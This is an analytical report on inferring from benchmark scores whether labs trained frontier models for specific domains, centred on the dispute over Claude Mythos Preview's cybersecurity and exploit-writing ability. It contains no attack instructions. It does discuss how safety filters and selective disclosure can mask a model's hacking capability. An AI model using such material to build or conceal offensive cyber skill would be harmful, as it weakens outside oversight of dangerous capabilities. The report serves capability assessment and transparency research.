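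Researchers disagree about whether maths training helps or harms programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training raised average puzzle scores from 9.07% to as much as 24.08% but impaired coding. Researchers may disagree partly because the difficulty of the maths problems affects the result. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on harder maths problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on a mixture of difficulties, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

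Maths may also be an unusually poor source of transfer. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,000 questions from each of six domains. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised them by only 5.0. The researchers think base models have already seen so much maths that more of it improves an already strong skill without teaching much that is useful in other domains.

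Later training can also hide most of the visible effect of targeting a domain earlier. In another experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model scored 38.3% on science after science training, but only 25.4% after further training on maths. Training on maths first and science second gave a science score of 40.8%.

### Working habits

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers. Training on longer tasks can also raise scores in other domains by teaching a model ways of working that are useful in many of them. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and similar work. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

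Changes in the model's habits could explain the gain. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at the software tasks, up from 37.5%. It also reread less, and its code changes added about a quarter as many lines as before. The gain is unlikely to be luck, since the trained model solved 77 tasks that the base model had failed and failed only about 35 that the base model had solved. The cause is less certain. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 examples of office work by Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up the habits of a stronger model rather than learning them from the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues also ran the training only once and did not compare it with an equal amount of software training.

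The office score itself rose by 17.5 points, which gives a transfer share of 0.33. That share is very rough because the test had only 40 office tasks.

Evidence from developers' own large training runs is mixed. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes agentic training with more than 100,000 code tasks and reports gains in other agentic work, maths and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning restricted to code and search did not improve scores on three tests of general tool use, while training on more general artificial tasks improved all three. The reports cover different models and tests, so both may be right.

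Even programming may be too broad to treat as one domain. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) finds that gains from training for SWE-bench don't consistently carry over to other coding work, even within the same software project. But in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 coding tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Four of those benchmarks came out after the training data was collected, though the gain on one of them was only four more solved tasks.

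The similarity of two domains is a poor guide to whether training in one will raise scores in the other. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared agents trained in different simulated environments. Training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents well for more realistic science tasks, while training on simulated household chores led to the worst results elsewhere. The environments that generalised best gave the agent a lot of information and required long plans. This is only a correlation across a few environments, but a security exercise on a large network has both features, so training on one may also generalise well.

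### Between programming and security

Li and colleagues studied the pair of domains that matters most here, coding and security, by comparing how models that shared a starting point or a family of post-training methods performed on interactive hacking exercises. The effect of coding-oriented post-training ranged from a substantial loss to a clear improvement. They attribute the difference to whether the training examples taught the kind of reasoning that security tasks require. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) makes the stronger claim that code-centred training "fails to transfer effectively" to security, but does so while explaining the need for its own training environment. Both works concern open models. The effect could be larger in frontier models, since Anthropic credits general training in coding and reasoning for much of Mythos Preview's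 security skill.

Transfer from security to programming has clearer support. *CVE-Factory* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to tasks built from more than 1,000 known software vulnerabilities. The model's score on LiveCVEBench, a security test, rose from 5.29% to 35.79%. It also solved 13 more tasks on Terminal-Bench, only four of them in the security category. The security examples raised its Terminal-Bench score more than an equal number of general command-line examples did. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that training models to write secure code also improved their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

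A developer could therefore include security exercises simply because they make a model better at programming, without meaning to improve its hacking.

### From a transfer share to a conclusion

An invented example shows how much depends on the transfer share. Suppose a new version gains 5 ECI points in general ability, measured on benchmarks outside both coding and security. It gains 15 points in coding and 13 in security, so coding has an excess of 10 points over the general gain and security an excess of 8. If a share s of the coding excess carries over to security, then

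unexplained security gain = 8 − 10s

We can turn this into a likelihood ratio if we assume that security training typically adds 5 points and that the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| | Share of 0.3 | Share of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Security excess explained by coding | 3 points | 8 points |
| Unexplained security gain | 5 points | 0 points |
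| Likelihood ratio for security training | 4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of security training, starting from even odds | 80% | 20% |

Given the same scores, an analyst who believes the lower share should think security training likely, and one who believes the higher share should think it unlikely. If both shares seem equally plausible, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the security jump is no evidence either way. This much uncertainty is realistic, since Huan and colleagues' results show the share moving from 0.80 to 0.36 when one benchmark is left out. The share can also fall below 0.3. When coding practice lowers security scores, as Li and colleagues sometimes found, the share is negative and the unexplained gain is more than 8 points.

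The calculation assumes that nothing carries over from security to coding. To relax this, let c and v be the points that coding and security training add in their own domains, and let r be the share of v that carries over to coding:

c + rv = 10

v + sc = 8

Solving these gives v = (8 − 10s) / (1 − rs). With s = 0.3 and r = 0.5, security training added about 5.9 points instead of 5. With s = 0.8, it still added nothing, for any r that keeps rs below 1. Transfer from security to coding therefore changes the estimate of how much security training added, but not whether it added anything.

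Security training is harder to detect the more it raises scores in other domains. If it adds 10 points in security and 3 in every other domain, the security residual (the actual security score minus the score predicted from other domains) rises by 7. If it adds 8 points in every other domain, the residual rises by only 2, which could easily be noise, and the other 8 points look like general improvement.

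To narrow the estimate of how much of a gain in security scores comes from coding, analysts could train open-weight models on coding alone and measure how their security scores change. The share might differ for a larger model or another training method. Analysts could also look at which security tasks improved. A gain from coding should be largest on tasks that mostly involve reading and writing code, and smaller on tasks that require knowledge programmers rarely need, such as how to move through a company network without a password.

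## What developers disclose, and cases where the answer is known

A statement from the developer can be more useful than another benchmark when a conclusion about a jump in security scores depends on how much of it came from transfer, and nobody has measured that. Developers' statements, legal filings, news of purchases and traces in the models themselves can all provide evidence of what a lab trained for, though some deserve much more trust than others. In a few cases a developer has said what it did, which makes it possible to check whether an outsider would have reached the right answer from the scores alone.

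### System cards and launch posts

A system card is the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model. Its section on training data usually reveals little. In November 2025, Anthropic listed five sources for Claude Opus 4.5: public web text, private data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data generated internally. By May 2026, Anthropic had cut this to a single sentence for Opus 4.8, and it used the same sentence for Opus 5 two months later. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ greatly in hacking ability, and the shared description can't help explain why.

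The absence of a statement is no more informative. Anthropic said in its launch post for Opus 5 that it had avoided cyber training for Opus 4.8, but the training and cybersecurity sections of Opus 4.8's card don't mention this.

Statements about a specific domain are more useful, though they often combine a fact with a guess. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". A developer knows what it chose to train on but has to infer what caused a skill, much as an outsider does.

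Developers also have reasons to deny training for a particular skill. Saying that a dangerous skill appeared by itself makes a developer look careful, and saying that it never aimed for better scores gives it an excuse for weak ones. An embarrassing admission is easier to believe. For example, Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated Opus 4.5's score of 92.8% without tools on AIME, the mathematics competition. Anthropic had removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one, or included the marker strings that some test makers add. Rephrased AIME questions and solutions still got through.

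Anthropic thinks one solution suggests memorisation because it ends with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, and then gives the correct answer, 237. The example isn't conclusive, because the model had found the right count, 27,904, a few lines earlier, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, whose numerator and denominator add up to 237. The model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. The rephrased questions that Anthropic found in its training data are stronger evidence.

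### Summaries required by law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which comes close to disclosing what the developer was training for. But the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define such terms. The law also has no exemption for trade secrets, which gives developers a reason to keep their answers vague.

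OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published summaries by the deadline, in varying detail, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* says several other major developers had published nothing by early 2026. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin describes OpenAI's document as a short summary. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic describe training data broadly, without details of particular datasets.

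Developers risk little by being vague, since the law sets no specific penalty, as Mondaq notes. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect to stop its enforcement. For now, disclosures under the law hardly help anyone who wants to know whether a lab trained a model for cybersecurity, because a statement like "We use code and synthetic data" would be true of every leading lab.

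The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, and the European Commission's template from July 2025 is more specific. It asks for:

- the names of large public datasets
- the web domains from which the developer took the most text (the top 10% by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies)
- the AI models that generated synthetic data, if they are on the market
- the amount of text, in very wide bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens

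A developer's answer to the question about synthetic data could reveal distillation from a rival's model, and a list of web domains full of hacking write-ups would be a clue that the model was trained for security. But the template doesn't require developers to state what share of the data concerns each subject, or how they used it in reinforcement learning. A lab could build thousands of security exercises in-house and fill in the form truthfully without an outsider noticing. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

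### Purchases

Labs buy expert work and training environments (simulated workplaces or computer systems in which a model practises), and journalists sometimes report these purchases. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. A month earlier, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

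A purchase of this kind is better evidence of intent than any benchmark score, because hiring 100 bankers is a deliberate decision. It is weaker evidence about a particular model, because the work may go into a later version, be used for tests instead of training, or go unused. Suppliers also sell to several labs, and a purchase that every lab makes doesn't explain why one of them is ahead.

In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of them, and that the two had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train on them. Funding the benchmark shows that OpenAI cared about research mathematics, but the only assurance that it didn't train on the problems is its own word.

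### Traces in weights and tokenizers

If a developer releases a model's weights both before and after a stage of training, outsiders can look for what changed inside it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did so in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on unrelated text.
2. They measured the average difference in internal activity over the first few tokens.
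3. They amplified this difference inside the model while it wrote.

The model then produced text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the prompt had not mentioned the subject. The method could in principle reveal a training domain without any benchmark scores. But it worked on models with very narrow training, and the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. A lab that trains on security alongside twenty other subjects would probably leave much fainter traces.

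Developers of closed models disclose less, but their tokenizers can provide evidence about the training data. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its developer builds it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore reflects what was in the sample. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used published merge lists to estimate that about 60% of the sample behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. The model's training data may have had different proportions, but a lab that expected its model to read little code would be unlikely to choose such a sample.

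A new tokenizer also complicates comparisons between versions, because developers usually change tokenizers when they pretrain a new base model. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer that splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so Opus 4.7 may differ from Opus 4.6 in more than post-training.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the ARC puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Anthropic mistakenly wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that it had trained the model only on ARC-AGI-1's public training set. It soon corrected the card to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with results from a semi-private set, on which it had not trained.

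The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, can indicate whether an outsider would have suspected that Opus 4.5 was trained for this domain.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 13.6% | 37.6% | 1.34 |
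| ARC-AGI-1 | 63.7% | 80.0% | 0.82 |
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 43.8% | 62.3% | 0.75 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 59.3% | 0.38 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.4% | 87.0% | 0.29 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 80.9% | 0.22 |

An outsider would have noticed the gain on the puzzles, but the gain on ARC-AGI-2 stands out more than the gain on the benchmark Anthropic had trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation also gave Sonnet 4.5 a smaller thinking budget, which may account for some of the gain.

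Google's Gemini models rose from 4.9% to 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 between versions 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, a gain of 2.17 in log-odds, and subtracting this rival's gain would have removed the suspicion. But Google may have trained on ARC puzzles too, which would make it a poor control. ARC's public training set is meant for training models, and OpenAI had already disclosed training an early version of o3 on 75% of it.

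Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 "did not undergo any training specifically for ARC-AGI-2". This can be true, but the model had still practised on hundreds of puzzles in the same format. An outsider should ask which related tasks were in the training data, both here and when Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and a missing gain

Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber ability of Opus 4.7 (April 2026) during training. It writes only that it "experimented with efforts" to do so, and does not say what the efforts were or how much of their effect remained in the released model.

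The CyberGym scores below come from gentic.news, the Cybench and Firefox scores from thezvi, the SWE-bench Pro scores from Noqta's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 with Record 64.3% SWE-bench Pro Score* (2026), and the OfficeQA Pro scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known security flaws) | 73.8% | 73.1% |
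| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 96% | 96% |
| Firefox, partial exploits | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| OfficeQA Pro (reasoning about documents) | 57.1% | 80.6% |

If scores on CyberGym had improved as much in log-odds as scores on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 82% on CyberGym. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of each CyberGym score is about 1.1 points, so chance can't explain a shortfall of more than 8 points. The benchmark hadn't reached its ceiling either, since Opus 4.8 later scored 78.8%. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that something kept cybersecurity performance from rising with coding performance.

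Readers couldn't have identified the cause of the flat security score from the benchmark results alone. Heavy training on coding and documents, with none on security, might produce the same score if little of the coding gain carried over. A model that had learned to decline some security tasks would also score lower without being any less able. The Firefox results suggest improvement instead, with partial exploits nearly doubling. Cybench doesn't distinguish the two models because both scored close to its maximum.

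The answer also depends on which score one uses for Opus 4.6. The 73.8% figure is a revision, and hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card gives 67%. Compared with 67%, Opus 4.7 gained 6 points, or 0.29 in log-odds, which is about two-thirds of its gain on SWE-bench Pro. Most outsiders would have considered that an ordinary improvement and not investigated further.

Safeguards could have misled them much more. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with filters that block risky security requests, and all the scores above come from tests without them. On CyberGym, Anthropic measured the effect of the filters:

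| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |

Cyber ability stayed roughly level with Opus 4.7 and rose with Opus 4.8, but someone who tested only the public versions would have seen it fall sharply with the first and decline again with the second.

Opus 4.8 scored only 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's general index, but its rate of full Firefox exploits was 8.8%, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. This is a further hint that Anthropic's efforts to hold back Opus 4.7 had worked, though Anthropic found the two models about equal on OSS-Fuzz.

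### Claude Opus 5 as a possible false alarm

A method for detecting targeted training should also give a negative result when there was none. Opus 5 is a test case for this, if Anthropic did keep cyber tasks out of its training. It produced about six times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Its general index score was also higher, by about 6.6 points, though that figure is rough because Anthropic used different sets of tests for the two models.

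An outsider who looked only at Opus 5's exploits would probably have wrongly inferred targeted cyber training. They would have been less sure if they had also considered that Opus 5 more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult engineering tasks, and that counts of full exploits exaggerate changes in ability.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are level on the general index, but Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation. This suggests that Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 specifically for exploitation, although comparing Opus 5 with its predecessor suggests that it did. Anthropic's account supports the inference from the Mythos 5 comparison. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness in dangerous domains partly to the training that Anthropic avoided.

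### Claude 3.7 and competition mathematics

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had "optimized somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for the work that businesses do. Its launch table compared the model, in its extended thinking mode where available, with two rivals:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3-mini (high) |
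|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 61.3% | 79.8% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.2% | 71.5% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 62.3% | 49.2% | 49.3% |

An outsider would have inferred this correctly from the benchmark scores. Claude was well behind in competition maths, roughly level in science and well ahead in coding. Epoch AI later found the same pattern in its domain residuals. Claude trailed DeepSeek R1 by only five or six of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, but it trailed o3-mini by more.

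Comparing Claude 3.7 with its predecessor would have wrongly suggested that Anthropic had only just started to focus on maths, because the score on the same test rose from 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61%. Most of that gain came from extended thinking, without which Claude 3.7 scored 23%. Anthropic had probably trained the new model on plenty of maths to teach it to reason at length. "Somewhat less" can still be a lot, and the comparison with rivals could only show that Anthropic had done less than they had.

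Anthropic also had a motive to say this, since it made a weak result look deliberate. The statement is believable mainly because later Claude models had the same profile.

### Google's drawings

Google has been open about working on SVG drawing. When it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised the model's ability to make animated SVGs from a text prompt, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, shared a video of animals on vehicles that included a pelican on a bicycle. Advertising a skill shows that a company cares about it, but not how the company trained the model for it.

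Castillo's study could not have detected this work, because training on SVGs in general raises a lab's scores on all the drawings together. To find it, an analyst would have to compare each lab's average drawing score with its general ability. With only seven models in the comparison, Google's average would stand out only if it were far above what its general ability predicts.

### Chess games in GPT-4's training data

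An older case appears in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper about supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The appendix mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. Games copied from the web by chance would have included many weaker players. The filter shows that someone at OpenAI considered the quality of the games, which no benchmark score could have shown.

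Three months earlier, outsiders had noticed that a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of chatting, was oddly good at chess. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, had OpenAI's models play hundreds of games against chess programs. The instruct model played at a rating of about 1750, though it made an illegal move in 16% of its games. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made errors much more often.

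Anyone comparing chess skill with general ability would have suspected that the older model was trained for chess, rather than GPT-4, the model for which OpenAI disclosed the chess data. OpenAI doesn't say in its paper whether the older model was trained on the same games. Chat training had probably made GPT-4's chess skill harder to bring out. A lab can therefore deliberately filter data for a domain, train on it, and release a model with no visible advantage in that domain.

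### How cases become known

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often the methods work. Most come from one company, and each developer had a reason to disclose them. Google was promoting a feature, Anthropic was explaining weak maths scores or reassuring people about hacking, and OpenAI needed to describe an experiment. Labs have the least reason to disclose the case that matters most to a suspicious outsider, in which a lab trains hard for a benchmark and presents the result as general progress.

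Selective disclosure can distort estimates of how often these methods detect targeted training. Suppose labs target 100 domains and the effect is visible in the scores for 50 of them. If labs disclose 20% of the visible cases, because they want to advertise success, and 5% of the others, outsiders learn of 10 visible cases and 2 or 3 invisible ones. The methods would then seem to detect about 80% of targeted training when they detect half. If labs instead mention training mainly to excuse weak scores, the estimate would be too low.

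## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity scores

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, largely because the model was so good at hacking. It published a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the same day. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the post that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

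Readers interpreted Anthropic's post very differently. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on any security-related tasks. T3-CIDERS (2026), a page hosted by Old Dominion University, describes the same post as being about a model "honed to excel" at hacking tasks. Anthropic's wording doesn't quite support either reading. It doesn't rule out security exercises in general coding data, and neither does Anthropic's later statement that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

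In the system card, Anthropic attributes the model's general jump to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, gave outside reviewers some details, and withheld the rest as sensitive. But Anthropic was addressing whether AI had sped up its research, which is a different question from the one in this dispute. The advances could have been in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or in the design of training tasks.

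### The argument for targeted training

Soon after the announcement, an AI researcher offered a rival explanation, acknowledging that it was speculation without inside information. The researcher thought Mythos Preview was probably the first model that a lab had seriously trained with reinforcement learning to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The researcher accepted that the model was probably also much larger than its predecessors, but expected size to bring only broad and modest gains.

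Much of the argument is that such training would have been easy. Open-source software provides a huge variety of practice targets, and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had environments for training models on software engineering, and it could have turned the hacking tests from its safety evaluations into training tasks. The researcher also reasoned that a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training on that skill, as with competition maths and programming, and seldom from making the model bigger.

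These are reasons to think the training was likely before looking at any scores, but they aren't evidence that it happened. Anthropic had the same software, environments and tests when it trained Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and says it avoided cyber tasks for both.

The researcher's evidence from the model itself was that it had improved hugely in cybersecurity, substantially in coding and less in most other areas. The AI critic Gary Marcus similarly said, in a comment thezvi quoted, that Mythos was "tuned to particular things" and no better than the last model at biology.

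The rival explanation predicts that, if other labs lack only the training environments, existing open models should be able to match Mythos Preview's hacking within about a year. But Anthropic also expected others to catch up quickly. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated 6 to 18 months. About five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, roughly double Mythos Preview's 29%, which is consistent with both explanations. An open model that matched Mythos Preview at hacking while remaining far behind it in general ability would be more informative, but it would show only that targeted training can produce the skill, not that Anthropic used it.

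### The gains outside security

The table compares Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity with its gains elsewhere. It lists both models' scores and the gains in log-odds. The ExploitGym scores come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, and the rest come from the system card.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
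|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 4.02 |
| **ExploitGym (complete exploits)** | 1.7% | 17.5% | 2.52 |
| GraphWalks (tracing links through very long inputs) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 1.85 |
| CharXiv (reading charts, without tools) | 61.5% | 86.1% | 1.36 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.12 |
| **CyberGym (reproducing known flaws)** | 67% | 83% | 0.88 |
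| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 82% | 0.88 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge, without tools) | 40.0% | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 0.49 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.38 |

The largest gain is in mathematics. The USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March 2026, after Mythos Preview's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. Three AI models marked the proofs. Two were Anthropic's, including Mythos Preview itself, which could bias the result, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 proofs.

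Mythos Preview's proof-writing score rose by 55 points, which security training alone could hardly have caused. Its gains in long inputs and chart reading were also larger than its gain on SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark. The claim that only coding and hacking improved a lot is therefore wrong.

But the large gain in maths may not reflect general improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2% on the same olympiad, and Claude models had long been weaker at maths than their general ability would suggest, so Anthropic may simply have started training its models more on proofs. The researcher who suspected security training similarly attributed the GraphWalks score to training on artificial tasks with long inputs. If Anthropic was running several such targeted efforts, one of them could have been for security.

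The two security benchmarks support different conclusions. The CyberGym gain is the same as the Terminal-Bench gain and smaller than the SWE-bench Pro gain, so it needs no special explanation. With the revised score of 74% that Epoch AI uses for Opus 4.6, the CyberGym gain falls to about 0.54 in log-odds. The ExploitGym gain is more than twice the SWE-bench Pro gain. However, log-odds gains are only roughly comparable between benchmarks with different slopes. ExploitGym also gives no credit for a partial exploit, so the rise from 15 to 157 successes out of 898 probably exaggerates the gain in ability.

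### Epoch AI's cybersecurity index

Comparing benchmarks one at a time makes it easy to pick the result one wants. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single scale, the Cyber-ECI. Epoch AI couldn't take the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general ECI, as it does for maths and software engineering, because that index contains almost no security benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the current version adds 34 security benchmarks and first estimates new difficulties and slopes from the general and security scores together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the other domains, so a sudden jump by one model is still visible.

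Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits.

Epoch AI adjusted the ExploitGym scores because the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. It treated 65% as the maximum score, which turns Mythos Preview's 17.5% into about 27%. This choice had little effect on the result. Most of the benchmarks use the average success rate, but Anthropic's SCONE-bench, a test on financial programs called smart contracts, gives credit if any of eight attempts succeeds. The fit can account for this as a difference in difficulty, as long as testers score every model on a given benchmark the same way.

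Much of the improvement comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, though ExploitBench's makers checked the results and transcripts. The older tests, Cybench and CyberGym, contribute little because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on both.

The gain appears on more than one benchmark. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed an exploit for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model in Cheng and colleagues' comparison completed any with the standard software. The version of SCONE-bench in the same post contains 12 cases reported after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, which memorised answers can't explain. However, either general security training or a broad improvement in coding would raise scores on all these tests.

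The jump is much less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the count may have risen because the organisations searched more. In curl, a heavily checked software project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

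A larger gain in exploitation than in discovery is slight evidence of targeted training, because a reward for successful attacks would improve exploitation more. But the difference has other possible explanations, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which left less room to improve, and exploitation tests tend to exaggerate gains.

### Two checkpoints under one name

Some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing different checkpoints. Outside testers had an early checkpoint before the launch, and Anthropic's partners received a later one on 7 April. Epoch AI found the early checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April checkpoint much stronger. Observers who saw no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have been right if they meant the early checkpoint.

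AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first results for the early checkpoint, including a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The early checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system. In May, AISI tested the newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

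| | Early checkpoint | April checkpoint | Chance of a gap this large if equally able |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 18% |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 11% |

Luck could easily explain either result by itself. Two gaps in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, but they rest on only 40 attempts. *How good is Mythos?* argues that the first round did not imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come very close to completing The Last Ones. The early checkpoint averaged 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, a gain of about 0.8 in log-odds, which is less than the gain on SWE-bench Pro.

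Epoch AI's comparison of the two checkpoints also has a weakness, because they were partly scored on different benchmarks. The ExploitBench result, for example, comes from the April checkpoint, while the result on CTI-REALM, a test of defensive work, comes from the early one. If the early checkpoint's scores come mostly from older tests where scores were already near the maximum, they are little evidence of how it would have done on the harder ones.

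If the gap is real and the checkpoints share a base model, later training must have caused the gap, because both checkpoints are the same size. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning produced much of the skill. It also fits Anthropic's explanation, if that training taught the model to write code and work independently for longer.

Comparing the two checkpoints' general ability would help distinguish between the explanations. If the April checkpoint was far better at security but barely better at anything else, targeted training would be the more likely cause. But Epoch AI has no general ECI for the early checkpoint, so this comparison is incomplete.

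### A larger model and a close rival

Mythos Preview's price suggests that it is much larger than the Opus models. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* lists Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. A high price could also reflect scarce computing power or a lack of competition, but thezvi also attributes the general jump to the model's size.

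If size raised Mythos Preview's general ability, it probably raised its cyber ability too, so what matters is whether cyber ability rose more. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview was about 5 months ahead of the company's trend. Its cyber lead was 7 months, only about 2 months more.

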